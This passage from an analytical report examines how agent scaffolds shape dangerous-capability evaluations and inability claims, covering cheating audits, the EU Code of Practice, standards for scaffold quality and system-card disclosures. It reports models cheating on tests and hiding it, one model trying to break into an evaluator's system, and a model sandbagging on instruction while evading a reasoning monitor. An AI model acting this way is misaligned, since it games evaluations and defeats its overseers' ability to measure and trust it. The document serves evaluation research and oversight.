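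Simpler searches are enough for some problems. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a search that finds "command not found" errors and lists the missing programs, without using a language model. An evaluator can install those programs and re-run the tasks.

A clean review is weak evidence if it covers few runs. If a fault affects a share q of runs and a reviewer notices a share d of the affected ones, the chance of seeing no fault in n runs is

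(1 − q × d)ⁿ

Mohl and colleagues assume that people notice 80% of faults and that software detects 50%. To rule out a fault in 5% of runs with reasonable confidence, a person would have to check about 75 transcripts and find no faults, while software would have to scan about 120 with the same result. Model X has only 40 runs, so a person who read every transcript would still miss such a fault about one time in five. The fault would affect two tasks, which is Model X's entire margin after allowing for chance.

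### When cheating raises the score

Evaluators also have to review successful runs, because an agent may have cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, so UK AISI uses an automated monitor and has people review transcripts before it publishes a score.

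Estimates of how often cheating succeeds vary widely. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its older logs and found that attempts were common but rarely succeeded on most of its tests. On Cybench, it confirmed that GPT-5 had found the solution online in three cases and o3 in one. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges. When the prompt did not forbid it, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, which inflated scores by up to five times.

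Kouremetis and colleagues cite earlier audits that found cheating in only 0.3% to 3.4% of runs. Those audits included failed runs in their totals, which lowers the percentage, and may also have used different models and prompts. Forbidding cheating in the prompt reduced it, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest wording.

The way evaluators score cheating can change the result completely. In June 2026, METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways:

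| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, so that a model gets no credit for skills it has not shown. But this can make the score too low, as can discounting looked-up answers, so a developer who wants to claim that a model lacks a capability has to close the loophole and run the task again.

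Developers could use such re-runs to discard inconvenient successes. METR's guidelines therefore recommend changing and re-running a task only if a clear bug made it differ from its specification, or if a new human trial shows that it is easier than before. CAISI found that its automated reviewers raised fewer false alarms when it gave them the intended solution and stated the rules more clearly.

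Sometimes an unintended solution is itself dangerous. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o had to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data. This does not show that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw, but the method would still be useful to an attacker who only wanted the server offline.

Cheating can also be a sign that the task is broken. UK AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. Counting this run as an ordinary failure would have hidden both the broken task and the attempted break-in.

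A scaffold can inflate a score even if the model does nothing wrong. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after running the evaluation that the official scaffold for TAU-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, gave the model examples from the test. They excluded the scaffold from their results.

### When a "real" failure comes from the scaffold

METR's label "real" means that the evaluators know of no easy fix for a failure, though they may find one later. It doesn't always indicate a limit of the model, because METR also applies it to failures caused by a scaffold that is too simple, if a better one would be hard to design or build.

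In 2024, METR counted it as a real failure when an agent had trouble fitting everything it needed for a long task into its context window. By 2026, OpenAI offered compaction as a setting, and GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it had compaction and access to its earlier reasoning. Models not trained to use these features might have gained less.

Claude Sonnet 4's failures on simulated networks might also have been counted as model failures, because the model issued so many irrelevant and faulty commands that no small fix would have corrected them. But the Incalmo action layer turned most of these failures into successes. Building such a layer takes skill, so attributing the earlier failures to the model might have been reasonable when estimating what amateurs could do with it, at least until someone published the layer, but it would have been wrong when estimating what a well-resourced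 team could do.

Evaluators can check whether the scaffold caused a failure by running the failed tasks in a different one. If the model now solves a task repeatedly, the first failure was not a limit of the model. If it fails again, this shows only that neither scaffold was enough. Evaluators can also supply the part that seems to be missing. If Model X completes its task when given a decryption program, the developer has to ask whether the threat actor could get one.

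Reviewers who read failed runs one by one can miss a problem with the whole scaffold. METR warns that some easily fixed limitations never show up as specific failures. For example, CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have held Claude Opus 4.5 back on CORE-Bench, but a reviewer who read only the CORE-Agent transcripts might not have noticed.

If reviewers still disagree about some failures, the developer can show how much the claim depends on them. Suppose the threshold is 20 of the 40 tasks, Model X has solved 17 after the re-runs, and reviewers disagree about four of the remaining failures. With a better scaffold, Model X might solve all four and reach 21, so the developer needs good evidence that at least two of them are limits of the model. If Model X had solved only 12 tasks, four more successes would have left it below the threshold, and the reviewers would not have to settle the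 disagreement.

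## What scaffold quality an inability claim must show

Reading failed runs can reveal faults in a scaffold, but it can't show that the scaffold is good enough to support an inability claim. Regulators, government institutes and independent evaluators have published expectations about elicitation, some of which mention scaffolds. Most describe how to do elicitation without specifying what result would show that it is complete, so the developer still has to choose a standard and defend it.

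### The EU Code of Practice

The most specific official requirement is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

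In Appendix 3.2, signatories commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They have to minimise the risk of underestimating the model and the risk that the model deceives the evaluators. The listed methods include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering and changes to the computing power a model may use while it works. Samwald and colleagues also set two minimum conditions:

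- The elicitation must match what the relevant misuse actors could do.
- It must match the way people are expected to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

Expected use covers any product the developer plans or is considering. It also covers products that already contain similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. Suppose the developer of Model X plans to sell it only as a chatbot, but knows that customers run similar models in coding agents. The developer has to test Model X in an equivalent agent unless it can rule out that use. The European Commission cites this part of the appendix in its guidance on AI agents.

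Matching a weak attacker is therefore not enough under the Code, because the elicitation must also be state of the art. However, Samwald and colleagues give no score or procedure in the appendix for judging what is state of the art. They also recognise in the preamble that a less advanced method may be enough if it can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception is sensible for a model that fails even the easiest tasks, but it doesn't help with Model X, because whether a simple scaffold can rule out the risk is in dispute.

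Evaluators need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can find and fix bugs or refusals that lower the score. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

Before release, signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities and supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples may be too few to reveal a scaffold fault, though the AI Office can ask for more. In the original test of Model X, the scaffold cut off important output in eight of the 40 runs. Five random transcripts would include at least one of those eight about 69% of the time, and the reader would still have to notice the fault.

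Signatories must also arrange outside evaluations, with some exceptions. One exception covers a model that is no more dangerous than an older model already judged safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. Since changing the scaffold can change which of two models scores higher, a developer who relies on this exception should compare them in more than one scaffold.

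### Guidance from institutes and evaluators

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the UK's AI Security Institute wrote for its own researchers. The researchers establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, run a pilot study and guard against test data leaking into development. When they build a scaffold, they look for and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools appropriately, and try every prompting technique that could improve the score.

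Researchers at the AI Security Institute report unsuccessful experiments as well as successful ones. A record of failed attempts to raise the score is useful for an inability claim because, unlike a single final score, it is evidence that further gains are hard to find. The institute describes elicitation as partly a craft and treats some of its advice as evolving norms. The checklist offers guidance on running good experiments but does not set a standard that scaffolds must meet.

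In the United States, CAISI published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, in January 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, described the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Government bodies from nine countries and the EU built on this draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They say evaluators should always grade every model's output the same way. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find the best each can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability. Evaluators who refine their methods should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

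The same reasoning supports using different scaffolds for different models, but the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover agent tests. It refers readers to other documents for scaffold design, including the NIST draft and METR's procedure.

In its 2024 guidelines, METR offered some baseline agents but expected AI companies to have significantly better ones. A developer whose scaffold only matches a public baseline has therefore done less than METR expected.

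Developers can easily claim good elicitation in general terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with Appendix 3.2 and found no mention of elicitation in five of them. OpenAI reported using scaffolding where relevant for GPT-5 but did not say which tests used it.

### Six possible standards

A developer could use any of six standards to argue that a scaffold is good enough.

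| Standard | Evidence that meets it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best public scaffold | A dated search of leaderboards and published code, followed by runs of the model in the leading scaffolds | Model fees, and work to connect each scaffold to the test |
| Native scaffold | Runs in the developer's own product, with its context management on and its instructions adapted to unattended use | Small, since the developer already has the product |
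| Match to the threat actor | A profile of the actor's skill, money and time, and tests by a team with at least those resources | Small for an amateur, prohibitive for a state |
| Parity with a reference scaffold | Equal or better scores on a harmless benchmark, with the same model in both scaffolds | Hundreds of runs in each scaffold |
| Plateau | A record of scaffold changes in which the latest substantial ones brought no gain | Weeks of engineering |
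| Failure of an independent team to do better | The best score of a skilled outside team with enough time and access | Staff time, security measures and possibly a later release |

A developer can also meet each standard in form only. For instance, it could claim to use the best public scaffold but pick the leader from a ranking made with a different model or kind of task. It could also connect a good scaffold badly, as in the coding case that Liu and Han cite. A developer can guard against this by first reproducing a published result for that scaffold with a model that others have tested.

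A developer can nominally meet the native-scaffold standard by running its product exactly as customers receive it, but the agent may stop to ask questions that nobody answers or wait for permission to run a command. Even a well-adapted native scaffold may not be the best one for the model, as GPT-OSS-120B's failure on browser tasks in Codex showed. Native scaffolds should still be included in the test because both customers and attackers can use them.

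**Matching the threat actor** is closest to the inability claim, which is about the scaffolds a particular actor could obtain. Its weak point is the choice of actor. A developer who describes a novice using a chatbot needs hardly any scaffold, but RAND's second study showed that novices can also run Claude Code. The AI Security Institute notes that actors differ in their skill at elicitation, subject knowledge and computing resources. A fair profile also has to include what the actor can download, such as Incalmo's code.

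Matching an amateur's work on a scaffold can be cheap. Wei and colleagues substantially improved a hacking agent within a budget of $36. No evaluator can match a state that spends hundreds of millions of dollars, so an inability claim that covers such a state needs a large safety buffer or a different argument.

Comparing the developer's scaffold with a reference scaffold is a good way to expose a broken one, and the comparison can use a harmless benchmark. But with too few tasks, it can miss a large gap. Suppose the two scaffolds get the same score but disagree on 13% of the tasks, the rate in Liu and Han's hardest coding tests. With 40 tasks, the developer's scaffold could still have a true score about 11 points below the reference's, compared with only about three points with 500 tasks. At the $0.64 per run that Wang and Zhang paid for programming tasks, running 500 tasks in both scaffolds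 would cost about $640.

A developer can pass a parity test too easily by choosing a weak reference scaffold, tuning its own scaffold on the benchmark, or using tasks simple enough that every scaffold does well. A good result may also fail to carry over to the dangerous tasks. For example, a scaffold that does well on coding may be unable to keep a connection to a remote server open, which many hacking tasks require.

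A **plateau** is more informative, because it comes from attempts to improve the scaffold for the dangerous tasks themselves. But small gains are hard to see in a small test. Suppose five changes each raise the true success rate by three percentage points. In a 40-task test, each change adds about 1.2 solved tasks, while chance typically moves the score by about 1.6 tasks from run to run. Each change could look useless on its own, even though all five together would add six tasks. The developer should therefore test promising changes in combination as well as one at a time.

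The changes also have to be substantial. Rewording the prompt 20 times may bring no gain if the scaffold discards the model's earlier reasoning, as the Standard harness did with GPT-6 Astra. A convincing record would include changes to the memory, the tools and the basic loop, and tests with at least one scaffold of a different design.

### Asking an independent team to do better

An independent team may think of methods the developer missed, and it has less interest in a low score. But its failure to improve the score is only as informative as its chance of success. Suppose a developer believes there is a 30% chance that some scaffold within the threat actor's reach would lift Model X to the threshold. If such a scaffold exists, a well-equipped team would find it 70% of the time. When the team fails, the probability that one exists falls to

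(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 11%

A rushed team with a 20% chance of finding it would lower the probability only to 26%. Yet the developer could report in both cases that independent experts had failed to do better.

Outside evaluators often have to rush. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 20 business days in the EU Code are closer to what scaffold work requires, since Palisade needed five weeks for its InterCode-CTF project on a model it could already use freely.

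Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information about the model, and the highest includes full access to the internals and the ability to fine-tune it. A team can build a scaffold with the lowest level of access, but the team needs generous usage limits and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Access to the model's written reasoning would help the team tell a refusal from a lack of ability. If the threat actor could fine-tune the model, the team must be able to do so too.

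An evaluator with more access could leak ways to bypass safeguards, misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or carry technical knowledge from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and logs of what evaluators do, though all of these take staff time.

### Which standards a claim needs

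The threat actor's profile determines which scaffolds count, and the other five standards provide evidence about the best score those scaffolds can produce. Running the model in its native scaffold and the best public ones is an easy way to look for a score that refutes the claim. Parity shows that the developer's scaffold is not unusually bad. These three standards provide little evidence about what a new scaffold could achieve, so a developer whose score is close to the threshold also needs a plateau in its scores and results from an independent team.

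A model that solves only one of 40 tasks in several good scaffolds may not need a month of outside work. Model X scored 12 against a threshold of 20, so its developer should at least have tried a reference scaffold on the dangerous tasks themselves.

### Model X in a reference scaffold

Suppose a reviewer now asks for that test, and the developer has not yet repaired its original scaffold, s₀. The developer runs Model X on the same 40 tasks in a public reference scaffold that has done well with other models. Model X solves 17 tasks, or 42.5% (95% Wilson interval about 29% to 58%).

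The original score of 30% had an interval with an upper end of 45%, so the claim that Model X was below the 50% threshold seemed well supported. The new interval includes the threshold. Model X may still be below it, but the developer can no longer say so as confidently, because anyone can download the scaffold that produced the higher score.

The developer might object that the difference between 12 and 17 could be chance. Suppose the reference scaffold solved the original 12 tasks and five more. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split as uneven as five to none would occur about 6% of the time, so the test doesn't quite establish that the reference scaffold is better. But the developer could be right about s₀ and the claim could still fail. The developer has to show that no available scaffold reaches the threshold, and even if both scaffolds have the same true success rate, the 17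 successes suggest that this rate may be higher than 30%.

The attacker may also be able to use both scaffolds. If the reference scaffold solved only nine of the 12 tasks the other scaffold solved, plus eight new ones, the two together solved 20, which is the threshold. But some of the extra successes could come from having another attempt.

If Model X kept solving 42.5% of the tasks, the developer would need a test of about 170 tasks to bring the upper end of the interval below 50%. That result would support a claim only about the reference scaffold. The first alternative scaffold the developer tried added five solved tasks, and three more would bring the model to the threshold. The developer therefore has to improve the reference scaffold until the gains stop, and then ask an outside team to try to improve it further.

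If Model X reaches 20 tasks during this work, the developer has to give up the inability claim. The developer could still argue that its safeguards are strong enough, or that older public models already offer attackers the same help. If the score stays at 17 after substantial work, the developer has a better argument than it had at 12, even though the score is higher, because it now has evidence about other scaffolds.

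### Publishing the scaffold with the score

An outside reader can't judge any of this work without knowing which scaffold the developer used. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers publish a "Harness Card" with every agent score. It would cover seven parts of the scaffold:

| Part | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Execution | The computing environment and the limits on steps and tasks |
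| Tools | The available tools, their formats and how they report errors |
| Context | Limits on text, methods of shortening it, and memory |
| Scheduling | The agent's loop and the rules for retries |
| Observability | The records the scaffold keeps |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's work |
| Governance | Permissions and points where a person must approve an action |

Such a card could have alerted readers to the limit on command output in Model X's scaffold. Zhang and colleagues also want evaluators who compare models to either use one disclosed scaffold for all of them or vary the scaffold deliberately. The smallest test that varies the scaffold has two models and two scaffolds, with everything else held constant.

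Such a test would help a developer who argues that a new model adds little danger. Suppose an older public model solves 11 of the 40 tasks in s₀ and 12 in the reference scaffold. Model X solves one more task than the older model in s₀, but five more in the reference scaffold. A developer who reported only the s₀ results would have understated the difference between the models.

The evidence for the proposal is weaker than it first appears. When Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But they had chosen models with similar published scores and scaffolds that ranged from minimal to full, so a high ratio was likely. Chance may also explain most of the variance between models. If outcomes varied between runs as much as in Liu and Han's hardest tests, three equally good models would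 show a variance of about 2.2 squared percentage points, close to the 2.4 that the experiment found. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much models differ in general, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it applies everywhere.

The case for disclosing the scaffold holds whatever this ratio is, because a score is hard to interpret or reproduce without knowing the scaffold. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop developers from choosing a scaffold for the result it gives, and a developer claiming inability would be tempted to choose a weak one. The card should therefore also list the scaffolds and changes that the developer tried and rejected, with their scores, much as the International Network recommends for changes to prompts.

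### Does the search for a better scaffold ever end?

A developer could object that "best available" is an impossible standard, because even after a month of work without a gain, a critic can propose another scaffold or ask for a second month. Barnett and Thiergart's argument that evaluators cannot tell whether their elicitation was the best possible supports this objection.

An inability claim about misuse partly avoids this problem because it covers only scaffolds that a particular actor could obtain. If the actor has $1,000 and several weeks, the developer can spend far more, try everything the actor could download, and stop when further work brings no gain. METR's guidelines limit the search in a similar way.

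The margin also affects how long the search should last. A method that might add one task is hardly worth a week of work if Model X is eight tasks below the threshold, but it could matter if the model is only two below. Developers can make the stopping rule more credible by writing it down before they see the final score, including which kinds of change they will try and how small the gains must be before they stop.

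This reply works less well for states. A developer can't outspend them and doesn't know what private scaffolds they have, so it can show only that its own search found nothing better. The reply also doesn't cover scaffolds that people build after the model's release.

### Does building strong scaffolds spread the danger?

A more troubling objection is that evaluators may create the capability they are testing for. To show that a model cannot attack a network, they build the best attack scaffold they can. If they publish it or someone steals it, attackers no longer have to build their own. The concern is realistic because the code for Incalmo, an attack scaffold, is public.

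Evaluators can reduce this risk by building a strong scaffold without publishing it. Under the EU Code, developers report their elicitation to the AI Office, so a regulator can examine the details while the public sees only a general description. An outside team can inspect the scaffold under a confidentiality agreement. The public version of a Harness Card could list time limits, the number of attempts and types of tool, but leave out attack programs and specialised instructions.

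Many scaffold improvements don't need to be kept secret. Of the scaffold changes that Palisade tested separately, the most valuable made the model's commands readable. Publishing such a fix gives attackers little they couldn't find in an ordinary coding agent. The case for withholding code is stronger when an action layer supplies skills the model lacks.

If evaluators withhold a strong scaffold, independent researchers cannot reproduce the score or look for faults in the scaffold. Some danger also remains, because attackers can still learn from the report that a certain kind of action layer works and may be worth building. But if evaluators avoid testing with strong scaffolds because of this danger, they have no evidence about what happens when an attacker builds one. The developer would then have to drop the broad inability claim, or limit it to attackers who could not build or obtain such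 a scaffold.

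## How developers and evaluators justify their scaffolds

Developers publish *system cards* with new models to report on capability and safety tests. These cards already include some of the information a Harness Card would contain, but they often describe the tasks in much more detail than the scaffold. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes more than 20 tests of dangerous capability but names the scaffold for only one group of them.

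### What developers reported in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's table of November 2025 is a useful baseline. The five developers that had not mentioned elicitation were Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The other three had reported the following, among other methods:

| Developer and model | Scaffold and tools | Attempts and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A code editor and a terminal in cyber tests, with resets and automatic summaries in one of them | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a virology test |
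| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tools in cyber tests, scaffolding "where relevant" | 12 attempts at hacking challenges |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds with reflection loops in tests of hacking, AI research and deception | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests |

Google DeepMind reported two ways of dividing the time in its AI research tests: 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Both add up to about 32 hours, so comparing them can show whether a model benefits more from more runs or from longer ones.

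The table records which methods a developer reported, not how well they worked. A developer who tried one scaffold for an afternoon would get the same entry as one who spent a month improving it.

A missing entry can also mean that the developer published no tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), DeepSeek had published no biological or chemical tests of its R1 model. Its problem in those areas was therefore a lack of published evidence rather than a weak scaffold.

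### What has changed since

At least two of the five developers now publish more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives methods and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and harmful manipulation. Meta has published a safety report on its Muse Spark model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines that report alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

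Publishing a report doesn't settle whether the elicitation was adequate. For example, xAI offers customers Grok 4.20 in both a single-agent and a multi-agent mode. A low score in single-agent mode would not support a claim that the model lacks a capability in multi-agent mode.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* sensibly proposes judging such documents by whether an outside reader can follow the reasoning from the measured behaviour to the safety claim, and then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. For an inability claim, the reader also needs to know which scaffold the model used when its behaviour was measured.

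### The scaffolds behind two recent assessments

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company varied scaffolding and prompts "where relevant", much as it said for GPT-5, but gives more detail about individual tests, especially in cybersecurity. The independent evaluator METR explained its choice of scaffold more fully in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table compares METR's assessment with some of the tests of Astra.

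| Test | Scaffold | Tools | Internet | Attempts or limits | Other scaffolds tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra: expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | Codex | Debuggers, disassemblers, up to 64 subagents | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Astra: ExploitBench (known browser-engine flaws) | Not named | Debugging tools | Not stated | Five attempts | Not stated |
| Astra: ExploitGym (known software flaws) | Not named | Source code and build materials | No | Token limit | Not stated |
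| Astra: Irregular's cyber tests | Not named | Not stated | No | Several attempts | Not stated |
| Astra: predicting which virus shells assemble | Not named | Python | Web search | Not stated | Not stated |
| Astra: debugging AI research | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: METR's software tasks | METR's own | Not stated | Not stated | 32 million tokens per attempt | Codex and a simple scaffold with compaction |

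OpenAI gives the most detail about the expert-led attacks, which helped it conclude that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That conclusion depends less on scaffold quality than a claim that Astra lacked the capability would, because one successful set-up is enough to show that a model has a capability.

These attacks also show how much a weaker set-up might have missed. Experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and broke out of its protections after 29 hours. The version it attacked lacked some security features, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In Irregular's tests, which ran offline, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. The two evaluators used different targets,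 so the scaffold and internet access may not explain the contrast. But a developer with only Irregular's results might have claimed that Astra could not attack well-protected systems.

### Correcting for refusals but not for the scaffold

OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound on capability, because other prompts, longer runs or different scaffolds could raise them. A claim that a model is unable to do something needs an upper bound. OpenAI calculates one for refusals in its biology tests by counting every refused question as correct.

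This correction changed the result of one test. Astra answered 63.3% of 60 questions about laboratory troubleshooting correctly, below the 80% threshold, but scored 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Excluding the refused questions instead gives about 86%, also above the threshold. On a test of published laboratory procedures, the correction raised the score from 41.4% to 45.4%, still below the 54% threshold.

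For the higher, Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also ran a *helpful-only* version of Astra, which was trained not to refuse. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, OpenAI reported the better of the two versions' scores, which was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI doesn't report a similar comparison of scaffolds.

Such a comparison would be useful for the virus-shell test, where Astra scored 0.528 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, both below the threshold of 0.600. The two models may have scored almost the same because the data allow no better prediction, or because both lack the same tool. Running Astra with a specialist design program would help distinguish between these explanations.

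In another biology test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Random guessing would score 20% if a correct answer means naming the one true binder. Astra is the stronger model, so its score of zero is suspicious and could reflect a fault in the test or the scaffold. OpenAI is retiring the test, mainly because some versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting that only one candidate was correct.

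### The threshold Astra did not reach in AI research

OpenAI also concluded that Astra is below its High threshold for AI Self-Improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research. It ran five sets of tasks for this assessment but does not name the scaffold for any of them. It discloses less about scaffolds here than in its other assessments, even though this conclusion depends most on the scaffold.

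In one of the five, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 32 (78.05%), which OpenAI reports as below its indicative threshold. Each additional bug would add 2.4 percentage points. OpenAI says that many of these tasks require searching through a lot of information. In the medical tests by Wang and colleagues, the scaffold mattered most when the material was too long for the context window. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know how the scaffold handled long material and why each of the other nine runs failed.

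Another of the five suggests that OpenAI has a stronger scaffold than the one behind the reported score. In its revised version of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI first used a "test-time compute harness" to generate high-scoring solutions. It then ran the models without this harness and ranked their solutions against the first set. This is a reasonable way to build a scale for comparing models, but if the harness helps a model find better solutions, the capability that matters for the threshold includes what Astra can do with the harness.

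OpenAI also cut the time limit from ten hours to five in a test where the agent has to improve a small language model. A shorter limit makes testing cheaper, but the results may understate what the agent could do with more time. OpenAI could check for this by running a few tasks for the full ten hours.

The conclusion also assumes that Astra did not sandbag. When OpenAI told Astra to answer dangerous-knowledge questions badly and hide it, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, though the same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a set of coding tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

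Astra did this only when instructed to, so the experiment is evidence of an ability and not of a tendency. But a developer can no longer dismiss sandbagging by arguing that the model is incapable of it, as Goemans and colleagues did for the models of 2024. It has to rely on evidence that the model isn't inclined to hide its abilities, or on methods such as fine-tuning that might bring them out anyway.

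OpenAI's conclusion may still be right, since its staff use Astra internally as a coding agent and may have seen where it falls short. But outside readers can't confirm the conclusion from the test results, because OpenAI has not disclosed which scaffolds it tried or how much they changed the scores.

### Reasons for choosing a scaffold

Evaluators give several reasons for their choices, and some of these support only comparisons between models.

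ARC Prize and CAIS run every model in the same simple scaffold so that results are comparable. This helps to rank models and track progress over time, but it provides little support for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because the shared scaffold may suit that model badly.

One justification for a scaffold is that it resembles the product. OpenAI ran the expert-led attacks on Astra in its standard Codex scaffold, which many customers use. Failure in such a scaffold is evidence about what people can do with the product as it comes, but weaker evidence about attackers who build a better one.

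One justification for a scaffold is that it performed best of the several tried. METR, for example, chooses a scaffold for each model using a small development set. Of the justifications given, this one comes closest to supporting a claim that a model lacks a capability. How much it supports that claim depends on how different the scaffolds were and how much work went into each.

An evaluator may keep a familiar scaffold because earlier tests found nothing better, as METR's February 2026 comparison did for two models. This saves money, but the evaluator should repeat the comparison on at least a few tasks with each new model.

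Developers sometimes compare the tested model with a stronger one instead of defending the scaffold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges the model to be below the company's threshold for automated AI research because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic similarly compares that model with its most capable one.

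If m is the new model and m₁ the stronger one, the argument needs both parts of this statement to hold:

max { f(m, s) : s ∈ S } ≤ max { f(m₁, s) : s ∈ S } < T

Sonnet 5's lower scores on every test are good evidence that it is less capable than Mythos 5, provided that the scaffolds suited both models. A poorly matched scaffold can reverse a ranking, as CORE-Agent did with Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. The conclusion that Sonnet 5 is below the threshold also depends on the evidence that Mythos 5 is below it. If evaluators underestimated Mythos 5 and it is actually above the threshold, Sonnet 5 could be above the threshold too, even if it is less capable.

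Developers make some scaffold choices for reasons unrelated to measuring capability. OpenAI kept Astra offline during ExploitGym and prevented it from installing software, to make cheating and escape harder. Such restrictions may still lower a score, so it needs the same allowance as any other offline score.

I find no justification based on the threat actor in OpenAI's account of its test scaffolds. The company considers attackers ranging from lone individuals to state programmes when it designs safeguards, but does not say which of them each scaffold represents. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains how it identifies scenarios in which the model could help someone cause severe harm, and acknowledges that its estimates of the harm are highly uncertain. Evaluators could use such scenarios to choose a scaffold by asking what the person in each one could build or download.

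A developer with doubts about its evidence can also decline to rule out a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, and in September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an early-warning level for hacking but not the capability threshold.

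### How much METR's conclusion depends on its scaffold

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is detailed enough to trace the scaffold's role. METR considered whether the model, or OpenAI's further development over the next six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or allow AI systems to survive and spread without human control. It concluded that both were unlikely.

METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then used the past rate of improvement to project a worst case of about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be capable enough to pose either danger.

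METR got the first figure with its own scaffold. It gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, and found only modest gains beyond five million. It also tried Codex and a simple scaffold with compaction. The model seemed to do worse in both, and its estimated time horizon in Codex was less than an hour.

These results show that METR had not chosen an unusually bad scaffold, but they are weaker evidence that no better one existed. METR could not run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks, it suspected that Codex was designed for a different way of working, and it had spent much less time improving the compaction scaffold. A well-tuned version of either might have performed better than METR's own scaffold.

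How much this doubt matters depends on which part of the conclusion is in question. Dividing the 20-hour level by each of METR's figures gives the gain a better scaffold would need to produce.

| Figure | Time horizon | Gain needed to reach 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value | 2 hours 42 minutes | 7.4 times |
| Upper end of the interval | 5 hours 50 minutes | 3.4 times |
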